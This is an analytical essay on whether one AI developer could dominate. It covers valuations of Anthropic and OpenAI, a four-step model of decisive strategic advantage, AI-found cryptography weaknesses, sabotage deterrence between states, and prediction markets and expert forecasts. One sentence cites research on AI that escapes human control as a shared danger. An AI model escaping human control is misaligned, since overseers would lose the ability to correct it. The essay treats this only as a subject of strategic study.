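In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus found a similar figure for innovation in general, estimating that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society. He compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Most of the benefit reached customers as lower prices. If innovators had kept most of it, profits would have risen much more as productivity grew.

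By this estimate, innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, and competition wears that share down by about 20% a year, while the benefit to everyone else continues. With a discount rate of 9%, for example, the innovators' share of the total is

7% × 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

This percentage does not apply directly to AI. It is an average for a whole economy, and a company that dominated its market would keep much more than the average. But rivals usually match a leading AI model within about three months, so the profit from any one model should disappear much faster than 20% a year. The 2.2% is also shared among everyone who contributes to an innovation, including the chip makers.

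Nordhaus's percentages are more useful as a check on the projections. If Goldman's $65.2 billion were 7% of the value that Anthropic's models created in 2030, that value would be about $930 billion. At 2.2%, it would be about $3 trillion, nearly a tenth of current American output. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment, so the value needed is somewhat lower. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, benefits on that scale are unlikely to arrive in four years, and Anthropic could reach Goldman's figure only by keeping an unusually large share of the value its models did create.

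A dominant developer might well manage that, but AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy without the leading developer collecting close to that amount.

### What the two valuations can tell

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Pejic, the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion and, together with a private sale, raised $107 billion. Investors most recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion when they put in $11 billion as the first part of a larger funding round, Sostav reports in *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*.

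Even the ranking of AI developers by value depends on how you measure value. At the top of the price range first offered to investors, Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion including stock options, but $1.02 trillion according to a Reuters calculation reported in Hospodářské noviny's *Snový nárůst tržeb, ale kladná bilance až v roce 2030*. On 26 November, Parekh (2026) in *AI* put the value of Anthropic's traded shares at about $1.2 trillion, slightly less than OpenAI's.

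Independent valuations disagree much more. Damodaran's first estimate was $1.475 trillion, with a worst case of minus $373 billion and a best case of $4.04 trillion. He later cut the main estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, when the offering price was $83. The research firm New Constructs went as low as $144 billion. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion in free cash flow in 2030 to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May. Goldman forecasts $33.6 billion. If Goldman is right, investors are paying almost entirely for what happens after 2030, so the share price is weak evidence about who will be ahead by then.

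The two valuations also can't show whether investors expect one winner. Let *W* be what the winner will be worth in today's money, *L* what the loser will be worth, and *p* the chance that Anthropic wins. In trillions of dollars,

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* = 1.5

(1 − *p*)*W* + *pL* = 1.25

Adding the equations gives *W* + *L* = 2.75. The two equations have three unknowns, so very different beliefs fit the same prices.

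| Loser's value | Winner's value | Chance that Anthropic wins | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.75 trillion | 55% | $2.75 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion | $2.25 trillion | 57% | $1.75 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.75 trillion | 67% | $0.75 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 100% | $0.25 trillion |

At one extreme, investors are betting 55 to 45 on which company will take everything, and the gap between first and second place would be $2.75 trillion. At the other, they expect a stable pair with Anthropic slightly ahead, and the gap would be $250 billion. Allowing for a chance that Google beats both would widen this range further.

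Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to who is winning. Anthropic's shares passed $110 on 1 December, which would value the company at about $2 trillion, assuming the same share count as in the $1.5 trillion valuation. If OpenAI's value had stayed the same, the odds in a bet on a single winner would have moved to 61 to 39. But Pejic attributes the rise partly to Anthropic's inclusion in a major stock index, which doesn't improve its models.

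How the two companies' values move together would be more informative. Suppose Anthropic releases a much better model and its chance of winning rises by five percentage points. If the loser would be worth nothing, Anthropic should gain about $138 billion and OpenAI should lose the same amount. If investors expect a stable pair with a $250 billion gap between winner and loser, the same news should move each company by only about $13 billion. Dividing OpenAI's loss by the change in Anthropic's chance of winning gives an estimate of the gap, but that change is hard to measure without using the share prices themselves.

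The news also has to be about one company's position rather than the demand for AI. Evidence that businesses want more AI should raise both companies' values, whether or not there will be one winner. Rolfes points out that investors can read accounts as news about one company or about the whole industry. If Anthropic reports a healthy margin and OpenAI a thin one, investors might decide that Anthropic is the better company, or that thin margins are normal in AI and Anthropic's healthy margin won't last.

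Larry Lang and René Stulz ran a similar test in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992), which measured how competitors' share prices respond when a company goes bankrupt. On average, the competitors' shares fell by 1%, because the bankruptcy was bad news about the whole industry. In concentrated industries with little debt, they rose, because the survivors stood to gain customers. AI is concentrated, but its developers' huge computing commitments resemble debt, so either result is plausible.

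The little evidence so far suggests that investors expect two winners rather than one. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed slower growth, which Damodaran attributed partly to OpenAI's gains in market share. If investors were betting on a single winner, and Anthropic's worse odds explained the whole drop, OpenAI's value should have risen by about $500 billion. It rose by only about $50 billion, from the roughly $1.2 trillion valuation OpenAI discussed in September to the $1.25 trillion at which it raised money in November. However, private valuations change slowly, and some of Anthropic's bad news probably lowered expectations for the whole industry.

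A proper test needs daily share prices for both companies. Altman has ruled out a public offering for OpenAI in 2026, so the test can't begin before 2027.

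## What winning would be worth in power

The best AI could give a country new weapons or access to its rivals' secrets, but the company that built it might keep little of that power. A developer can keep the money its customers pay, but its government will want to control any tool that breaks codes or disables weapons. In 2026 the US government was already moving to do so. Researchers disagree widely about whether such tools could let anyone dominate the world.

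### Four steps to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages big enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Both definitions set such a high standard that the United States has not met it, despite having the world's strongest armed forces for decades.

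Even a country that met the standard might not use its advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win any confrontation, but might lose a few cities or years of trade. A country with an overwhelming advantage would win while losing almost nothing.

A single developer would have to get through four steps:

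1. It gains a large capability lead.
2. The lead yields a military, cyber or economic tool that could overpower rivals.
3. The developer deploys the tool before rivals match it or learn to defend against it.
4. Its own government doesn't take over the tool or the company.

The chance of reaching the end is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

where each *p* is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. If every step has a 50% chance, the total is 6%. If every step has an 80% chance, it is 41%.

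Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make the outcome look too unlikely if the forecaster treats the steps as independent. A developer with a huge lead is more likely both to find a powerful tool and to deploy it in time. The second step, finding a powerful enough tool, can also happen in several ways. If military, cyber and economic tools each had an independent 20% chance of being powerful enough, there would be a 49% chance that at least one was.

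A country can skip the fourth step and use the work of all its developers, so it is more likely than any one of its companies to gain a decisive advantage.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That is about eight times as long as the current American lead over China in AI.

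The American nuclear monopoly had large effects. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war. After the war, the bomb reassured Western Europe and helped the United States feel safe enough to cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by 1947.

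But the United States couldn't impose its will on the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The Western allies beat the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bombers that the United States sent to Britain as a warning weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States also failed to stop the Soviet bomb project, so it wouldn't have met the condition of preventing its main rival from competing.

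One reason is that the United States had few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and kept none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. President Truman also did not want to start another world war. By the time the United States had a large arsenal, the Soviet Union had the bomb too, partly because spies had given it the design.

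One case can't provide a base rate, and AI is easier to copy than the bomb. Each bomb needed plutonium or uranium that took huge factories to produce, while a developer can copy a finished model in minutes. A lead in AI is therefore quicker to use, but also easier to steal.

No company gained much power from the atomic bomb. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and the government paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear materials and stopped Americans from sharing the technology even with Britain, which had helped to develop it.

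### Two companies find weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such a weakness could become the kind of tool the second step requires, because whoever could secretly read encrypted messages would know their rivals' plans. Old messages would be at risk too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

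The companies' joint statement says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public (quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*). The findings don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. But the companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how close the weaknesses are to a working attack.

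The announcement is evidence against long-lasting exclusivity, because two developers made such discoveries independently within months of each other, though they haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three rivals has a 10% chance every month of finding the weaknesses that the first developer found. The first developer then has a 73% chance of still being the only one to have found them after one month, 39% after three months and 15% after six.

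Defenders can also make the tool useless by changing their encryption. US and British officials had been aiming to complete the switch to post-quantum cryptography by the start of 2031, but Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. A company that wanted to exploit a weakness would have kept quiet and hoped that everyone else took until 2031.

The announcement also shows how quickly a government can claim a say in such discoveries. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. When later findings did concern cryptography in use, Anthropic and OpenAI first consulted the government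 about what to disclose and when.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report described in The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become formal requirements.

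*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, took the joint statement to mean that the companies were still running tests. Both accounts could be right if the companies still check what each new model can do but have stopped looking for new attacks.

Government control at home doesn't keep a discovery exclusive. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign developers would do the research that American ones could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in their statement. The argument is plausible even though both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, because Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind.

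### Using a lead to fix software

A developer whose model leads in cyberattack skills can give defenders early access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

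The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase in disclosed flaws, though some organisations may have used other developers' models or just looked harder. The number of disclosed flaws also doesn't measure how many computers are safer, because attackers can learn from a disclosure where to look, and many hospitals and water companies take months to install a fix.

In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that defenders had a "limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many of the signatories sell security or AI services and would profit from the preparations. Still, a window of months is about what one would expect if rivals match a leading model in three months and open-weight models follow a few months later.

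Once a defender fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including Anthropic. A developer seeking a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare would have kept the flaws secret and saved them for one large attack. The risk is greatest early on, when the leader can find flaws faster than everyone else can fix them.

Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the longer run. Human defenders struggle with the number of systems they have to protect and the speed of attacks, and AI can help with both. But attackers will always be able to penetrate some networks, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND report.

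### Could a lead of months be decisive?

People who expect a short lead to be decisive usually expect AI research to accelerate enormously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there was a rapid intelligence explosion, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). In that case, a few months might separate AI about as capable as humans from AI far more capable than them. Aschenbrenner argued that the resulting military advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrents.

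Research would have to speed up 16-fold for a three-month lag to be equivalent to the four years of the nuclear monopoly, and 40-fold for it to be equivalent to a decade. The researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that research would speed up 2- to 20-fold.

Four years of nuclear monopoly wasn't enough for the United States by 1949, but superhuman AI might use its lead much better than the generals did. It would still have to build whatever it designed, and in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho point out that almost nobody has worked out how long this would take. They find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research. But they object to the claim that technologies such as molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft would follow within a year or two, because its proponents rarely examine how hard these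 are to build.

Denain and Ho propose choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources required to build it. They don't argue that construction would necessarily be slow. The only public example they could think of is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

Growth that fast would make a short lead very valuable. If a leader's robot factories double their output every four weeks, and a follower starts building identical factories 13 weeks later, the leader will have about 9.5 times the follower's output for as long as both keep growing at that rate. But no country has an economy like that yet, and building one would take mines, power lines and a great many robots before the doubling could begin.

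Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that a country with a decisive advantage must be able to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept. Suppose its rival has 600 nuclear warheads. An attack that disabled 95% of them would leave 30. For an even chance that none survived, the attack would have to disable each one with a probability of

(1/2)^(1/600) ≈ 99.9%

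and this assumes that failures are independent. One mistake about where the missiles are could spare dozens at once. Delaney also notes that countries can completely disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, which would protect them from most cyberattacks. Swarms of tiny drones might block some launchers, but probably not all of them.

### Adopting AI widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first matters less than most people think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies technologies that many industries can use, such as machine tools and computers, and finds that the countries that adopted them most widely gained the most power. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the dominant economy. Ding attributes this largely to the number of American engineers who could bring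 new machinery into ordinary factories.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* applies this reasoning to AI and calls the contest with China a marathon of adoption. Armed forces may be especially slow to adopt AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* considers a lead of three to six months almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that when everyone can use the same ideas, the advantage goes to whoever has the hardware and trained people to apply them fastest.

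Ding's cases are better evidence about economic strength than about weapons. The United States built the atomic bomb before nuclear technology had spread through its economy, and a cyberweapon might need only a small team. Much of the disagreement about first-mover power is therefore about whether AI will resemble electricity, which took decades to transform factories, or will produce at least one weapon that works before AI has transformed the economy.

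The evidence so far supports those who doubt that a lead would last. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that these advantages haven't produced a durable lead because AI spreads too easily. But this evidence is a weak test of Aschenbrenner's view, since AI wasn't yet doing most of the research.

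A lead can also bring influence over weaker countries even if it brings none over a strong one. Matan Chorev of RAND expects the United States and China to have trouble turning AI into geopolitical dominance, because they still depend on others for resources and markets. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Chorev also expects them to pull further ahead of emerging powers, none of which has all the chips, money, talent and energy needed to build frontier models. A country that relies on American models for its hospitals and tax offices may find it hard to refuse an American request.

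### Rivals might attack first

A rival that expected to lose everything might try to stop the leader before it finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any country that came close to dominating AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence. They also suggest, in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on data centres if China were about to win.

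Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

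Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but conditional probabilities can be multiplied even if the claims are dependent. The first claim is about what China believes, so China could attack even if a decisive advantage were impossible.

China would have reason to distrust any American promise not to abuse such an advantage, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had it. But China would have no obvious moment to attack, since the United States could add computing power gradually and no single data centre would clearly justify a war. China might also prefer copying American models to attacking, especially while it is only about half a year behind. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes.

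The effect of a delay on competition between developers depends on which ones are delayed. A six-month delay at Anthropic alone would probably put OpenAI or Google in front, while an equal delay at all three would mainly help China catch up.

Other researchers think threats of sabotage would make war more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give rivals less reason to try one. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger added that countries are reacting to guesses about the future and could easily misread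 one another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how belief in a decisive advantage can create a race. In their example, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets none. Whatever the other does, each country gets more by racing, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. But if racing alone brought no decisive advantage and was worth only 2.5, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

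*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar analysis to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control. These shared dangers could make cooperation possible.

The US government can't wait for researchers to settle the matter. RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) argues that committing to one strategy too early or too late would close off better options. According to Clark, in *Import AI 473*, the underlying strategy paper compares seven approaches, from American dominance to a worldwide halt, and names five uncertainties on which the choice should depend. One is whether any country can gain a decisive advantage. If the United States could gain one and keep it, acting alone might be sensible. If AI spreads too easily for that, no country will be able to dictate terms to others, and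 pursuing dominance would create a great deal of danger while bringing very little power.

### What the company would keep

Suppose an American intelligence agency used a weakness that Anthropic had found to read another government's messages. The United States would gain the secrets, and Anthropic might gain a contract or some goodwill. If OpenAI had also found the weakness, the agency wouldn't need Anthropic.

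A developer can bargain with its government only if it has something the government can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how little protection a small lead gives, since the military had other suppliers. A 12-month lead would make the leader much harder to replace, but it would also give the government a much stronger reason to take control of the company. Taking the first step towards a decisive advantage therefore makes the fourth step harder.

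The next table shows how two forecasters might fill in the four steps for the period through 2030. The percentages are assumptions chosen to show how far the answers can differ.

| Step | Expects explosive progress | Expects gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gains a large lead | 50% | 10% |
| The lead yields a tool that could overpower rivals | 60% | 15% |
| Someone deploys it in time | 60% | 20% |
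| The government doesn't take over | 30% | 20% |
| **Decisive advantage for the country or the company** | **18%** | **0.3%** |
| **Decisive advantage for the company alone** | **5%** | **0.06%** |

The two forecasters' estimates of the company's chance of world domination differ by a factor of 90, mostly because they disagree about the first three steps. Better evidence about how governments behave would narrow that gap very little. Both think that if anyone comes to dominate the world, it will probably be the government. Anyone who fears concentrated power should worry about that outcome as much as about a company takeover.

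Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called cooperation between AI companies and the government essential to America's commercial leadership and national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, OpenAI Vow To Speed Up Encryption Shift On Cyber Risk*.

One power developers do keep is deciding who gets a new capability or a warning first. Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos to repair their software before the public had access to it. In December, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, received a briefing on the cryptography findings that he couldn't share in full. The Block reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks". Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value that week, so early knowledge would have been worth a lot of money to a trader.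 A developer can have this power with a lead of only a few months, though it is far from world domination.

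## What prediction markets, expert panels and scenarios say

Traders, expert panels and at least one AI system have published odds on the AI race, but none of the forecasts below is about whether a single developer will dominate by 2028 or 2030. The market odds are about which company will be in first place on a particular day, and some company will be first even if none dominates.

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at about 60%. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known exchanges, both let people bet on which company has the best AI model.

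### What counts as the best model

Both exchanges settle these bets with Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. As Contrary Research explains, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. It turns the votes into scores with a method similar to chess ratings, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). If model A scores *a* and model B scores *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

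1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google was already first in mid-October. In the last full week of November, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points and Anthropic's highest-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,507. Under the rating formula, voters would prefer Google's answer about 53% of the time. A company can therefore win the bet with a model that most people would struggle to distinguish from its rival's.

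Other rankings put a different model first. Claude Fable 5.2 was only eighth on Arena that week, but it had just overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It also led Arena's web development ranking. People who ask everyday questions may not notice what makes a model better at a long coding job.

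Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* gives the rules for Kalshi's current market. Kalshi uses Arena's ranking without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. It first compares models by a rank based on how many others are clearly better, given the margins of error, so models with different scores can tie. On IT之家's November figures, which may include the style adjustment, Meta's Muse Wonder would have tied for first place despite scoring 15 points less than Gemini 4 Carbon. Kalshi breaks such ties by score, then by number of votes, then by release date.

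According to *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a tie on Kalshi paid nobody in 2024. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of January* shows that Polymarket settles exact ties alphabetically, so Anthropic would win a tie with Google.

### Two years of changing favourites

Kubinec reports in *Prediction markets* that when Kalshi's market for the end of 2025 opened in November 2024, traders broadly agreed that OpenAI would win. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI rose to 35% and was the favourite for two weeks. Google then moved ahead, and in May a play-money market on the same question had Google at 47% and OpenAI at 24%. Google's odds on Kalshi passed 91% only after the company released Gemini 3 in November.

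Traders therefore became confident roughly six weeks before the deadline, when the likely winner was already on the leaderboard. The choice of leaderboard also mattered. OpenAI had the top score on the Epoch index on 31 December 2025, but the OpenAI contract in a similar Polymarket market paid nothing, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model at the end of December*.

Traders have changed their minds about 2026 as well. At the end of 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 65% chance of being first at the end of June, Kubinec reported. By April, a contract on Anthropic being first at the end of that month cost 90 cents, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*. Kalshi's odds in April for the end of the year were 51% for Anthropic, 26% for Google and 15% for OpenAI.

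Lance! reported that Kalshi's odds on 14 August were 66.2% for Anthropic, 14.5% for OpenAI and 9.4% for xAI, which left about 10% for everyone else, including Google. By mid-October, Google was first on Arena. On 13 October, Polymarket gave it a 70% chance of being first at the end of the month, against 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. The August odds are therefore a poor guide to who will win on 31 December.

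These prices seem to follow whoever has the best model at the time. A smaller Kalshi market on LiveBench coding scores fits this pattern. In August, Anthropic led by two points, and its year-end contract cost nearly 60 cents. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compared this price with the forecasts of what it described as a panel of eight experts. The panel's median was 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, because most members thought a new OpenAI coding model could change the ranking before the deadline. If Anthropic wins, the traders' Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.16 and the panel's 0.42. If it loses, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.12.

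### A market with 89 traders

Some of these prices reflect very little money. As of June 2026, only 89 people had traded in Polymarket's end-of-year market, for a total of about $10,000, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. A single contract in an earlier monthly market, on whether xAI would be first at the end of January, had 2,909 traders and $1 million in trades. Kalshi's year-end market is also much busier, with $8.72 million traded by mid-August.

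Prices in the thin market were inconsistent with each other. In late July, Google's contract cost 12 cents, OpenAI's 9, xAI's 3 and DeepSeek's 2, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Two placeholders, "Company B" and "Company D", stood at 50 cents each. Only one company can win, so all the prices should add up to about $1, but these six alone add up to $1.26. Trading in the OpenAI contract totaled $194, so one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the odds.

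Busier markets can be wrong too. At the end of 2025, Polymarket gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being acquired within a year, which Kubinec took as a sign that the traders weren't very rational. Anthropic went public instead. Kubinec also described suspicions of insider trading after a group of users made more than $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. Kalshi forbids people with inside information from trading. Insider trades can make a price more accurate, but they also give other people a reason not to trade.

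The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found that Polymarket and Kalshi's heavily traded markets on the 2026 US midterms predicted the winners about as well as the standard forecasting models, according to 世界新聞網's *期中選舉Polymarket賭盤最後贏錢只有頂尖1%玩家*. About 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the winnings, so a few skilled traders may be responsible for most of that accuracy. Few of them are likely to trade in a market where only $10,000 has changed hands.

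Even a perfectly accurate market price on a company finishing first couldn't show whether that company dominates. If no rival is about to release a model, a contract on the leader should cost nearly $1 the day before the deadline, whether that company is one point ahead or three years ahead of everyone else.

### A machine's forecast for OpenAI

One forecast, FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model that is widely regarded*, covers something more than first place. In November 2026, FutureSearch, a company whose AI system researches questions and writes forecasts, estimated when OpenAI would release a "step change" model, one that "leads on a majority (>50%) of major LLM benchmarks simultaneously" for at least four weeks after release.

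| Deadline | Chance that OpenAI has released such a model |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | 10% |
| 15 June 2027 | 25% |
| 31 March 2028 | 50% |
| 31 December 2030 | 75% |

The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. FutureSearch's 90th percentile is "never", so FutureSearch gives that outcome at least a 10% chance.

The main argument against a quick success is that leading developers release new models every two to six weeks. A rival could end OpenAI's lead by winning enough individual tests, even without a better model overall, and the developers have different strengths: Anthropic in coding and agents, Google in automation and OpenAI in mathematics. OpenAI also holds models back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results on alignment tests. In favor of a quick success, FutureSearch points to unreleased OpenAI models that do much better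 than GPT-6 Astra, including one that scored 0.875 on a computer-aided design test where Astra scored 0.594.

FutureSearch expected a model in the GPT-6.2 class soon, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, thezvi found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. Artificial Analysis ranked it second. Astra was the most obvious candidate for the step change but seems to have fallen short, so the 10% probability for January now looks slightly too high.

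The percentiles imply that OpenAI's chance of success is about 40% a year until March 2028 and about 22% a year after that. A falling rate is reasonable, because each release that fails to sweep the tests is more evidence that no developer can. But FutureSearch also moved its later dates further into the future to match its answers to related questions, which partly explains the long tail.

The machine can process far more text than a human analyst, but it relied partly on leaks and rumours, and on Anthropic's own comparison of the two companies' models. The question is also hard to score because it doesn't specify which tests are "major" or who will judge the result. A 12-month capability lead would be much harder to achieve than four weeks ahead on most tests, so OpenAI's chance of one by the end of 2030 should be well below 75%. That upper limit is too high to be much use, and it doesn't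 apply to Anthropic or Google.

### Experts who predict each other's votes

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. We can infer little about concentration from this figure. Two companies with 10,000 employees each would together be worth $20 million per employee if each were worth $200 billion, or if one were worth $390 billion and the other $10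 billion.

The median expert in that survey also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion. If that happens, some of the value of AI will have gone to newcomers, although they might be building on a dominant developer's models.

The panel has been too cautious about AI progress. The same survey asked what share of a set of very hard programming problems the best model would solve, as an indicator of how much AI could help with AI research. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had solved three between them.

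The survey of April and May 2026 had a similar problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would be 80% reliable on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey finished.

These experts still thought that AI able to replace most office workers was a long way off. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together these give roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2030 must be lower. Jack Clark's 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 concerns a narrower ability, but the two views are hard to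 reconcile. The panel's record of underestimating progress is a reason to move some way towards Clark's view.

Critics found a different flaw in the panel's first survey. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

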